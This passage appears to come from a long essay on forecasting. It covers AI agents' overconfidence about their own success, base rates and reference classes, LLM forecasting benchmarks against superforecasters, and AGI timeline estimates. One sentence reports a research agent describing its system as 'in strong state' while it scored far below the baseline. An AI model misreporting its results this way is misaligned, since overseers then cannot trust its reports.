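Agents that had read only the task and the existing code were also overconfident, with Gemini's estimates averaging 99 per cent, but they were slightly better at telling successes from failures than agents asked afterwards. For a randomly chosen pair of tasks, one that GPT-5.2-Codex solved and one that it failed, the estimate made beforehand was higher for the solved task 62 per cent of the time. The figure was 58 per cent for estimates made afterwards, and guessing would give 50. Kahneman and Tversky suggested judging an editor with two manuscripts in the same way. The other two models showed the same pattern, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance.

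Seeing a plausible solution may have made the agents less critical. On one task, an agent estimated a 45 per cent chance of success beforehand and correctly named the main risk, that the right setting might be hard to identify. The agent that reviewed the finished code estimated 82 per cent, but the code failed. People also tend to judge a detailed scenario more probable than a bare claim.

Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered estimates for good and bad code about equally, so it did not help the agent tell them apart. Using recorded outcomes to correct the agent's ordinary estimates statistically worked much better. The typical gap between stated and actual success rates was 0.01 after this correction, compared with 0.30 under the bug-hunting instruction.

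Language models tend to discount their own record even when it is in their context. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming contracts, one after another, and chose the tasks so that a model could solve about half of them. Each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and all the earlier contracts and results stayed in the model's context. At the ninth contract, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was still above 50 per cent. Kahneman's textbook team also made a forecast that ignored the relevant record it had available.

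Claude's Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to turn down more contracts and earned more as a result. GPT-4.1 barely changed and roughly broke even. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices made sense given their own estimates. A model that believes it has a 70 per cent chance of success expects to earn $0.70 − $0.30 = $0.40 from a contract, so it should accept. If its true chance is 50 per cent, it earns nothing on average.

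The agents' optimism did not reliably fade on longer tasks. In another of their experiments, the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through programming problems. *ResearchGym* (2026) reports that an agent doing AI research called its system "in strong state" when the system's average score was about 17 and the baseline's was 3,395.

### Looking up past attempts instead

The simplest lookup replaces an agent's confidence with its measured success rate. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) has the data to compare the two. Three models each estimated their chance of solving each of 100 command-line tasks from its description alone, then each attempted every task 32 times. GLM-5.2 is one of the strongest models that anyone can download, and the other two are small enough to run on a personal computer. The last column shows *p* × (1 − *p*), the Brier score from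 predicting the model's overall success rate *p* for every task.

| Model | Success rate | Average forecast | Brier score of its forecasts | Brier score of its success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 0.40 | 0.24 |

For all three models, using the model's success rate as the forecast for every task gives a better score than its 100 separate forecasts. Subtracting a model's average optimism from every forecast would lower its error score by the square of that optimism, which for Qwen3.5-9B is 0.38² = 0.14. Each model's forecasts would then score about the same as its success rate, so the differences between them carry little useful information.

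This comparison favours the lookup, because in practice the success rate would have to come from earlier tasks. On a harder set of tasks, GLM-5.2's success rate fell from 73 to 62 per cent, so the old rate was 11 points too high, while the model's own forecasts were 15 points too high. For Tmax-9B, both errors were about 24 points. So the old success rates were at least as accurate as the models' forecasts, but a success rate from easy tasks can still be far too high for hard ones.

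A narrower reference class could include only earlier tasks on which the agent estimated its chance of success at between 80 and 90 per cent. If the agent solved 12 of 30 such tasks, its next estimate of 85 per cent should be treated as about 40 per cent.

An agent can also store its past attempts and retrieve those most like the present task. Suppose it has to update the software on a server and finds six earlier updates, two of which failed because the disk was full. These updates form a reference class with a base rate of four successes in six, and the failures give the agent a reason to check first for a full disk, which a simulation might have missed.

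*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to AI research. A language model, acting as the world model, reads records of real experiments and predicts how proposed ones will turn out. The system then adds the real outcomes of a few of the top-rated proposals to the records. This should be a good use of a small number of real experiments, because the top-rated proposals are the most likely to be overrated. The paper contrasts this with WMRL, which rescales the model's predictions to fit real results without changing their ranking. WMRL's correction resembles Flyvbjerg's uplift for construction budgets, but is refitted at every training step.

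### Actions that cannot be undone

When an agent can undo its actions, it may not need to predict much, because it can try several times. Tmax-9B solved 55 per cent of the command-line tasks on a single attempt, and 84 per cent at least once in 32 attempts. But it still had to recognise which attempt had worked, and it did this poorly. When Suvarna and colleagues gave it 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task and asked it to pick one, it picked a correct attempt on 55 per cent of tasks, although 85 per cent had at least one.

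Some actions can't be tried and then undone, such as making a payment, sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file. Li and colleagues tested whether simulating such actions first helps, using the online shop, where an attempt ends at checkout. Before paying, the agent simulated the purchase and went ahead only if the simulator predicted success. Otherwise it kept shopping, up to a maximum number of checks.

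| Agent | No checks | Up to 2 checks | Up to 4 | Up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 62.0% |

Checking helped every agent, but allowing more checks did not consistently help more. Li and colleagues think that repeated checks change what the agent sees and therefore how it behaves. Another possible reason is that an agent that keeps trying until a basket passes will end up with some baskets that passed only because the simulator was wrong.

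A simulator's approval is less reliable for an agent that makes more mistakes, even though that agent needs the check more. Suppose the simulator passes 90 per cent of correct shopping baskets and 30 per cent of wrong ones. If the agent fills 30 baskets in 100 correctly, 27 correct and 21 wrong ones pass, so 44 per cent of the approved purchases are mistakes. If it fills 80 in 100 correctly, 72 correct and 6 wrong ones pass, and only 8 per cent are mistakes.

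The agent should act only if

chance of success × gain > chance of failure × loss

If deleting an old folder saves $1 but costs $99 when somebody still needs it, the agent has to be more than 99 per cent sure that nobody does. An agent that is right only 40 per cent of the time when it reports 85 per cent confidence can't judge by introspection whether it meets that threshold.

The reference class may be too small to help. Suppose 50 similar deletions have all gone well. Even if each had a 6 per cent chance of doing harm, the probability of all 50 going well would be 0.94⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent. Ruling out a 1 per cent risk to the same standard takes about 300 deletions without harm. Few agents will have that many close matches, so their designers may need to pool the records of many agents or include deletions that are less similar.

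Simulation can still help by revealing a specific danger, such as another program that reads the folder every night. Finding no danger is weaker evidence, since language models often miss side effects. It is safer to make the action reversible. The agent can move the folder to a bin for a month, hold an email for ten minutes, or run an update on a copy of the database first. The copy is an accurate simulator, like the one in the tests by Qian and colleagues, and the agent only has to look at the result once. An agent can't test a payment to a stranger this way, and if it has only a short record of similar payments, it should leave the decision to a person.

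## Do language models forecast events better when they start from base rates?

Language models also forecast events in which they play no part, such as elections, wars and interest-rate decisions. Good human forecasters seem to start from a base rate, and a developer can tell a model to do the same by adding one sentence to its prompt, the written instructions it receives. Researchers can then compare forecasts made with and without that sentence while keeping everything else the same, an experiment that research on human forecasters lacks.

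### A test of 38 prompts

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Each model answered 100 yes-or-no questions about December 2024, after its training data ended, and could not search for news. The questions came from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. One asked whether the company X would declare bankruptcy, and another whether a French airport would be warmer in a week's time.

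A control prompt asked only for a probability. The other 37 prompts each added advice or encouragement. The base-rate prompt asked how often similar events had happened, then told the model to start from that frequency and adjust it for the case. The table shows how some of the prompts changed the Brier score, where negative numbers are improvements.

| Advice in the prompt | Change in Brier score |
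|---|---|
| Say how many of 100 similar cases would end this way | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate, then adjust | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| Imagine that the event did happen, then that it didn't, and explain each | −0.008 |
| Imagine different scenarios | −0.007 |
| Use several reference classes | −0.004 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose, evaluate and select an answer | +0.033 |

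The models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227, so the two best prompts improved their scores by about 5 or 6 per cent. Neither gain was statistically significant after correction for the number of prompts, which is needed because about two of 37 useless prompts would pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance. The published corrected p-value is 0.77 for both, apparently because the correction was applied twice. Applying it once gives 0.13 for the frequency prompt and 0.25 for the base-rate prompt, still well above the 0.05 threshold.

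Schoenegger and colleagues also planned a simpler analysis in advance, and it found both gains significant. But it treated four models' answers to the same question as independent evidence, which overstates the certainty of the result. The prompts that asked for imagined scenarios did almost as well as the base-rate prompts, and the differences are within the noise. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer base rates to simulation.

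The two harmful effects were much larger and clearly significant. Bayesian reasoning is the kind of updating that the forecaster of North Korea's missile launches did after each piece of news, but the models had only the question. Their forecasts were 20 points from 50 per cent on average under the Bayesian prompt, compared with 13 under the control. The models probably revised too far on weak evidence, although step-by-step reasoning also moved forecasts 17 points from 50 per cent and did no harm.

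In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues added OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, which reason at length before answering, and tested 18 longer prompts. None of the prompts improved accuracy significantly. Combining the base-rate and frequency prompts improved it by only 0.004, and combining the base-rate prompt with step-by-step reasoning did not improve it at all.

The only significant effect was a loss of 0.023, from a prompt written by superforecasters. The instruction was to think of two or three related statements and judge how the odds would change if each were true. Forecasts under this prompt averaged 50 per cent, while each model's average across all prompts was between 41 and 45 per cent. Political experts had also raised their probabilities after imagining several futures for Canada.

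### Repeats on newer models

Asking models to start from base rates has not become more useful as models have improved. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had models predict the results of economics experiments from the researchers' published plans. The models ranged from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. One alternative prompt asked for a structured reference class drawn from earlier studies, and another asked for a mixture of scenarios. Neither consistently beat the original prompt.

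Using a program to search for the best prompt wording has had mixed results. Wilson, an engineer at the forecasting platform Metaculus, found in 2025 that it clearly helped GPT-4.1-nano, moderately helped GPT-4.1 and did nothing for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports that an optimised prompt barely affected performance. Reasoning models may already consider base rates without being told to, which would make the advice redundant, but none of these experiments tested that explanation.

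### How forecasting systems work

Most serious AI forecasters in 2026 are more than a model with a prompt. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes a "scaffold", a program that leads an ordinary model through a long research process. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* outlines the one built by the company Cassi. Suppose the question is whether a parliament will pass its budget by 31 March:

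1. The system breaks the question into smaller ones, such as how often the budget has passed on time and what the party leaders said this week.
2. It writes search queries, collects recent material, and discards what is old or irrelevant.
3. Several models each make a forecast.
4. Another model reads their reasoning and gives the final probability.

The first of those smaller questions is about a base rate and the second is about details of the case, so a system like this can use both views even if nobody tells it to.

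Some developers also tell their agents to start with the outside view. The agents in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), by Ye, Wang and colleagues, can search dated news, read articles and run code, for example to calculate a base rate or run a simulation. Their instructions include "Set the outside view first". *AlphaBet* (2026), by Ye, Zhang and colleagues, gives the same instruction to an agent it trains by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on the agent's Brier score.

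Both papers report ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes, but neither tests whether the outside-view instruction helps. In *Forecast-Dojo*, the research tools improved the Brier scores of all 12 models, while a notebook carried from one date to the next improved the scores of only six. The ablations in *AlphaBet* covered training on several dates per event, gathering evidence and scaling the reward. Running the same agents without the outside-view instruction would test its effect.

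Surveys of developers give weaker evidence. After its spring 2026 tournament for forecasting bots, Metaculus asked the bots' makers about their methods. Among 41 bots, estimating base rates explicitly had a correlation of 0.02 with performance, and scenario analysis had one of −0.10. Checking similar questions or prediction markets had a correlation of 0.34, but with 33 features tested, this could be luck. The previous autumn, explicit base rates had a correlation of 0.38 among the prize-winning bots, so the link between base rates and performance is unstable at best.

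### Models against a plain base rate

A model that ignores advice about base rates may still forecast better than a base rate. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, took 3,000 settled yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket and gave six models only the wording of each. The baseline was the share of questions that had resolved as yes, used as the forecast for every question. These are the scores on questions that resolved from mid-2025 onwards:

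| Forecast | Brier score | Skill against the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.210 | 3% |
| Base rate | 0.216 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.234 | −8% |

The Claude models used some information in the questions that the base rate misses. The larger Qwen model's lead over the base rate could be due to chance, and the smaller one did significantly worse than that single base rate. As in Tetlock's 25-year test, the baseline had an advantage because it was calculated from the outcomes it was forecasting, but it was also crude. A separate base rate for each kind of question would probably have been harder to beat.

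A statistical forecast can also be blended with a language model's, as with the planner's school. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), adding a language model's forecasts to a statistical forecast changed its score from 0.1737 to 0.1691, an improvement of just under 3 per cent. But *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of numerical forecasting in which removing the language model from several systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it.

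*When Do Language Models Add Value?* also compares a model's forecasts after seeing an outside probability with its forecasts from the question alone. Seeing the probability improved the model's Brier score from 0.102 to 0.098. But it also raised the correlation between the model's forecasts and that probability from 0.60 to 0.84, and cut the gain from combining the two by more than half. So a model that works alone may do better to start from an outside probability, while one whose forecast will later be combined with that probability should make its estimate first.

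### Models against skilled people

In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead of GPT-4.5, the best model on ForecastBench, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer detect a difference in accuracy between superforecasters and several systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind.

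ForecastBench generates one of its two kinds of question, dataset questions, automatically from series such as share prices and temperatures. A model can often answer these by looking up past data. If a French airport is unusually warm on 8 December, for example, past Decembers will show that it is usually cooler a week later. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, and 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard by July.

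Market questions come from forecasting platforms and often concern one-off events, such as whether Ukraine would regain Crimea by the end of 2024. In July, Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on these questions, though the overall comparison was still too close to show that the system was better.

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament, where both teams forecast the same new questions. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than 90% of the time. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer tournament.

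*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim that AI has matched superforecasters. It objects that ForecastBench compares new systems with forecasts that people made in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating. Superforecasters normally work in teams and revise often, so this is a strong objection to the claim that AI has matched them at their best. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its statistical link to the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

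Good Judgment also argues that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are really dataset questions, and it suspects that systems copy the market. When GPT-4.5 saw market prices, its forecasts correlated with them at 0.994. Dominus (2026) calculated in August that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had significantly beaten the price it received, after allowing for the number of tests. Those forecasters included the superforecasters' median, so the human comparison has the same problem.

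An AI system can appear to take the outside view when it is copying other people's forecasts. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast the US central bank's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did. The system listed a market-based tracker and Polymarket as its "outside view", but a market price is other people's forecast, not a record of how often something happened.

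According to Good Judgment, superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025 they gave a cut a probability of 100 per cent, while the market's probability was in the low 90s. They were right, but their Brier score on that one question was better by less than 0.01.

### Plain, conditional and causal forecasts

A plain forecast gives the probability of an event, such as a school opening late. A conditional forecast gives that probability if something else happens, such as the town hiring an extra building crew. A causal forecast gives how much hiring the crew would change the probability. A base rate can provide the first two forecasts but can be badly misleading for the third.

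In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) imagines someone asking in 2025 whether the economy would be worse in 2027 if the Democrats won in 2026. The answer might be yes simply because a bad economy turns voters against the Republican president and then lasts into 2027. The forecast would then be accurate without measuring how voting for Democrats affects the economy.

The school example shows the same problem in numbers. Suppose a town has records of 100 projects, half of which were in trouble by the halfway point, and that towns mostly hired extra crews for the troubled ones.

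| | Late with an extra crew | Late without one |
|---|---|---|
| In trouble at halfway | 28 of 40 (70%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| On track at halfway | 1 of 10 (10%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| All projects | 29 of 50 (58%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |

Someone who looks up only the last row will conclude that extra crews cause delays. Yet projects with an extra crew were late less often in both groups. If trouble at the halfway point is the only relevant difference between the projects, the effect of hiring crews for all of them is

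late if all hire a crew: 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%
late if none do: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55%

The crews therefore cut the chance of delay by 15 points. The 58 per cent is still a good forecast for a neighbour who hears only that the town has hired a crew, because the news suggests that the project is in trouble. The town already knows whether it is, so it should compare 70 with 90 per cent if so, and 10 with 20 if not. A planner with no records who pictured more bricklayers on the site would also predict that extra crews reduce delays.

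An AI forecaster can check for such hidden causes more thoroughly than a person can. Alexander notes that ten yes-or-no background facts produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, which is far too many for people to forecast but which a machine can cover at modest expense. The forecaster can then change the action while holding those facts fixed. This corrects only for the facts somebody thought to include. If better-run towns also hire more crews, and the records don't show how well run each town is, the crews will look more effective than they are. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but of no studies of how well it works.

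FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* restricts causal forecasts to cases where there is one decision maker, the forecaster has full context, the decision is coming soon, and the choice is hard to reverse. Full context matters because a forecaster who knows everything the decision maker knows learns nothing more about the situation from the choice itself. FutureSearch sells these forecasts. Few decisions outside a single organisation meet all four conditions.

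### Testing causal forecasts

According to Alexander, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on plain ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025. The systems sometimes seemed not to understand what a conditional question meant. In November 2026, researchers at the institute thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions, but they expected gradual improvement. They were working on a benchmark to measure the gap.

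Causal forecasts are harder to score because a town either hires the crew or doesn't, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Randomised experiments address this by letting chance, rather than anything about the person, decide who gets a treatment. The difference in outcomes between the two groups then estimates the treatment's effect. All but two of the 39 studies that Vivalt collected were randomised, so models that predicted their results were making causal forecasts.

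GPT-6 Astra, the newest model Vivalt tested, predicted 862 effects from 21 papers published from May 2026 onwards. Its mean squared error, with effects measured in standard deviations, was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers and 0.040 for predicting no effect. The other papers are a crude reference class, since the full collection covered subjects as different as school phone bans and shop prices.

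A closer reference class would contain earlier studies of the same treatment and outcome. In a separate collection of development programmes, averages of such studies predicted a new result with a median error of 0.093 standard deviations. Astra's median error on the recent papers was 0.053, but the two sets of studies differ too much for a fair comparison. Experiments with detailed plans may also be the easiest to predict, and economists can't randomise most of the decisions that governments ask about.

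The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use a strategy game for such questions. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes a test built from Freeciv, a free game modelled on Civilization in which players found cities, trade and fight wars. A forecaster reads a report on a game in progress and answers questions about later turns. The game then continues.

To score answers to a causal question, the researchers can copy the saved game, change one thing and continue both versions many times. Suppose a city falls in 60 of 200 continuations without a new wall and in 30 of 200 with one. The wall has lowered the risk by about 15 percentage points, and the researchers can compare a forecaster's estimate with that figure. They chose to add the wall themselves, so nothing in the game prompted it.

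The game can also produce many examples of rare events, such as the sudden collapse of an empire, that take decades to accumulate in real politics. But Freeciv has fixed rules that a model may have learned from manuals and players' guides, so its absolute scores in the game will be weak evidence of how well it forecasts real wars. Alexander expects the comparison between question types to carry over better. If a model forecasts plain outcomes well in the game but misjudges the effects of changing one thing, it may well have the same weakness when forecasting real events.

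## What if a case fits several reference classes, or none?

A town is halfway through building a school, has hired an extra crew, and is on track. In the records of 100 projects described above, 46 per cent of all projects finished late. So did 58 per cent of those with an extra crew, but only 10 per cent of those that had an extra crew and were on track at halfway. The school belongs to all three classes, so the forecaster has to decide which rate to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

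### Narrow classes and small samples

The English logician John Venn described a version of the problem in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. A doctor advising an Englishman with tuberculosis can't just pick the more specific class, because neither class contains the other. Records of Englishmen with tuberculosis who moved to Madeira would help, if there are enough of them.

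The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. This is sensible, but narrower classes have fewer cases, and his rule doesn't specify how many are enough for the statistics to be reliable.

Suppose the town is building a timber primary school on a steep site. Building times for schools just like it have a variance of 16 (a standard deviation of 4 months), and the town predicts the average time of some class of *n* past schools. That average is slightly off because it comes from a limited number of schools. It may also suffer from a mismatch, meaning that schools in the class take longer or shorter on average than schools just like this one:

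squared error of the class average ≈ mismatch² + 16 ÷ *n*

| Class | Past schools | Mismatch | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All schools | 400 | 3 months | 9.04 |
| Primary schools on steep sites | 16 | 1 month | 2 |
| Timber primary schools on steep sites | 2 | 0 months | 8 |

The middle reference class is the best choice here. If there were 40 timber schools on record instead of 2, the narrowest class would be the best choice, with an error of 0.4. The school's own variation adds another 16 to the error whichever class the town uses.

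The town doesn't know the mismatches, but it can predict each past school's outcome from the others in its class and see which kind of class gives the smallest errors. Servranckx and colleagues took a similar approach in their tests on real projects. This method can't help when the narrow class is almost always empty, as it is when the class is past days whose weather matches today's.

### Does another definition of probability help?

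Many philosophers treat the reference class problem as an objection only to the theory that defines probability as frequency. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that the rival theories have the same problem. One of them defines a probability as the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, but the set-up could be this building site, any site with this builder, or any site in a wet winter. Another counts equally possible outcomes, so the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities.

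Defining probability as a degree of belief avoids the reference class problem if the only requirement is that a person's beliefs be consistent, but the theory then gives the town no reason to prefer 10 per cent to 58. If the theory also requires beliefs to match known frequencies, it has to specify which ones. Hájek therefore claims that some theories avoid the problem, but only by giving up most of the guidance people want from a probability.

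Hájek suggested treating every probability as conditional. The chance of finishing late is 58 per cent given an extra crew, and 10 per cent given an extra crew and a project on track, so the figures no longer contradict each other. He conceded that this doesn't tell anyone which condition to use for a decision. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that the open question is which objective facts should constrain people's beliefs about a single case.

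### When will AI transform the economy?

The town could at least test its reference classes for the school on past projects. Forecasters who ask when and how fast AI will transform the economy have proposed very different classes, and they can't test them that way.

The economist Robin Hanson looked for earlier transformations of similar size. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he divided human history into eras of roughly steady growth, measuring the earliest one by population:

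| Era | Time to double | Speed-up on the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60-fold |

If another jump followed the same pattern, growth would again speed up 60- to 250-fold. Hanson put the new doubling time at a week to a month, although dividing 15 years by his own ratios gives roughly three weeks to three months. He estimated the date by counting doublings. The economy doubled nine times in the hunting era and seven in the farming era, and had doubled ten times so far in the industrial era, so the next jump looked overdue. Comparing the industrial era with an earlier one, in which animal brains doubled in size 16 times, suggested a date of around 2075.

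Hanson's class has two jumps, or three with the growth of brains, and the count depends on how one divides up the past. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post that also uses estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong, lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0: 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20. Growth accelerated over several centuries, then stopped accelerating in the late twentieth century. Someone extrapolating from this list would be extending a trend that recently slowed, whereas Hanson sees a sudden jump between two steady rates.

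In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. Economists call these general-purpose technologies because most industries end up using them. They took decades to change the economy because firms first had to reorganise their work. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the layout around them, and the benefits didn't show up in productivity figures until about 40 years after the first power stations. A forecaster who uses this reference class will expect AI to have large but gradual effects.

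The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed two more classes, one from a fellow blogger and one of his own, in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). He called the resulting argument "reference class tennis".

| Reference class | Past cases | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps in economic growth | Farming, industry | Output doubles within weeks or months |
| General-purpose technologies | Electricity, the internet | Gradual change over decades |
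| Beliefs that a new world is coming | Religious prophecies | Nothing much happens |
| Changes in how designs arise | The origin of life, human design after evolution | A break too large to predict from earlier trends |

Yudkowsky complained that people can always pick a reference class that fits the outcome once they know it. They can class AI with farming if growth explodes, or with failed prophecies if nothing happens.

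The choice between the first two classes depends largely on what AI does. People had to redesign factories around electricity. If AI can also do the redesigning, reorganisation may no longer limit the pace of change, and general-purpose technologies become a poorer match. Hanson made a related argument for his own class. Wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, so machines that replace human attention would affect everything at once. Both sides need an inside view of how AI works before they can choose a reference class.

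### Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. He asked what someone should believe about when AGI would be built if they had been isolated since AI research began in 1956 and knew only how much effort went into it each year and that nobody had yet succeeded.

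The simplest answer is to use Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, as the forecaster of North Korea's missiles did with her quarters. After 64 years without AGI, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20 per cent chance in the 16 years to 2036.

But Laplace's rule gives an ambitious research project a 50 per cent chance of success in its first year and a 91 per cent chance in its first ten, which is absurd. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the chance for the first ten years rises to 99 per cent. This is the reference class problem again, since nothing about the research shows how to divide it into trials.

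Davidson replaced Laplace's rule with a more general one:

chance of success in the next trial = 1 ÷ (*N* + *n* ÷ *v*)

Here 1/*N* is the chance before anyone has tried, *n* is the number of failures so far, and *v* is the number of imaginary successes, which sets how firmly one holds the starting estimate. With a higher *v*, each failure lowers the chance by less. Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2 and *v* is 1.

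Davidson's central starting chance was 1/300. With *v* at 1 and 64 failures, the chance for the next year is 1 ÷ (300 + 64) = 1/364. To get the chance over 16 years, multiply the chances of failing in each one:

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 = 95.8%

That leaves a 4.2 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. Most of the answer comes from the 1/300, and Davidson used reference classes to choose it:

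| Class | Chance of success in the first year | Davidson's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | 1/300, or 1/50 if optimistic | Most informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

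The conjectures had the best data, but Davidson doubted that solving one is much like building AGI. He thought the first class was the most relevant, but its data covered only 11 successes, so he had to adjust for the missing failures. He called all four arguments fairly weak and preferred a starting chance between 1/1000 and 1/100, which gives a 1.5 to 8.9 per cent chance of AGI by 2036.

Other choices also changed the result. The central estimate was 8 per cent when trials were defined by growth in researchers' working years, and 15 per cent when they were defined by growth in computing power. People have always tried to automate their work, so one could even start counting in 5000 BC. With a starting chance of 1/300, this earlier start cuts the estimate to 0.22 per cent. Giving ancient years less weight because far fewer people were alive raises it to 2.9 per cent.

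Davidson's overall estimate was 8 per cent, and plausible choices gave anything from 1 to 18. He left out evidence about how close researchers were to AGI, which he acknowledged some people consider the most important kind. Progress since 2021 has produced a great deal of this evidence, so his figures are now more useful as a starting point to update than as a forecast.

### Must the new case come from the same process as the old ones?

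Hanson's critics objected to using the method at all for something so new. In June 2008 he wrote that people tend to make excuses for treating their own case as an exception, and warned readers to expect such excuses about the next jump in growth. Yudkowsky replied with a dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), in which a character named Plato argues that the dead must return to life because sleepers always wake, and dismisses every difference between death and sleep as an inside view. His opponent asks why life isn't more like a candle, which burns out and doesn't relight.

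Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view works for textbooks and Christmas shopping, where people have done similar tasks many times and met similar delays. He compared this to drawing another ball from the same barrel. The new case should differ from the old ones no more than they differ from each other. Engineers, though, can calculate how a new bridge will behave even if nobody has built one like it, because they understand its parts precisely. He thought that perhaps neither method would give a good forecast for a new process whose parts are poorly understood.

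In *The Weak Inside View* (November 2008), Yudkowsky argued that a trend may break when its cause changes. Human engineers had kept computing power growing at a steady rate for decades. If minds that think a million times faster took over their work, progress ought to speed up. He didn't claim to know by how much, and thought this kind of causal reasoning could support only rough predictions about direction.

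A reader objected that computers do more of the design work with each generation of chips, and this has only kept the rate of progress steady. The objection has some force, but progress in that period still depended on how fast engineers worked, so we can't tell from that record what will happen once machines replace them.

Hanson answered that he had meant only that people neglect outside views, not that outside views always win. He thought comparisons become less useful as cases differ more, but saw no sharp point at which they become worthless. He argued that two things can be compared if they share a useful abstraction, and that social scientists often use abstractions that leave out the detailed causes. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised Hanson would be if the series of growth jumps didn't continue, a reply that is apparently Hanson's put the chance at between a quarter and a half. In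 2010 Hanson added that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and he suggested also checking the track record of abstractions such as "intelligence" and "self-improving".

Hanson seems right that reference classes don't suddenly stop being useful as the match gets worse. In the school formula, the error of a reference class's average rises smoothly as the mismatch grows, so a poorly matched class should get less weight, but rarely zero. But Yudkowsky is right that the evidence for reference classes doesn't carry over to a class of two or three jumps. That evidence comes from students, transport projects and tournament questions, where forecasters can find many similar cases. Nobody has shown that a few loosely similar cases predict better than a rough causal argument.

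### How much does "outside view" cover?

In 2019 Kokotajlo had recommended using the outside view far more than people naturally would. Two years later Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, asked people to stop using the term. He had heard it applied to all of these:

- working out how often something happened in a reference class
- extrapolating a trend
- averaging the answers from several methods
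- shifting an estimate by feel to offset a suspected bias
- deferring to experts, markets or conventional opinion
- doubting a claim because it sounds weird
- relying on a general sense of how likely such things are

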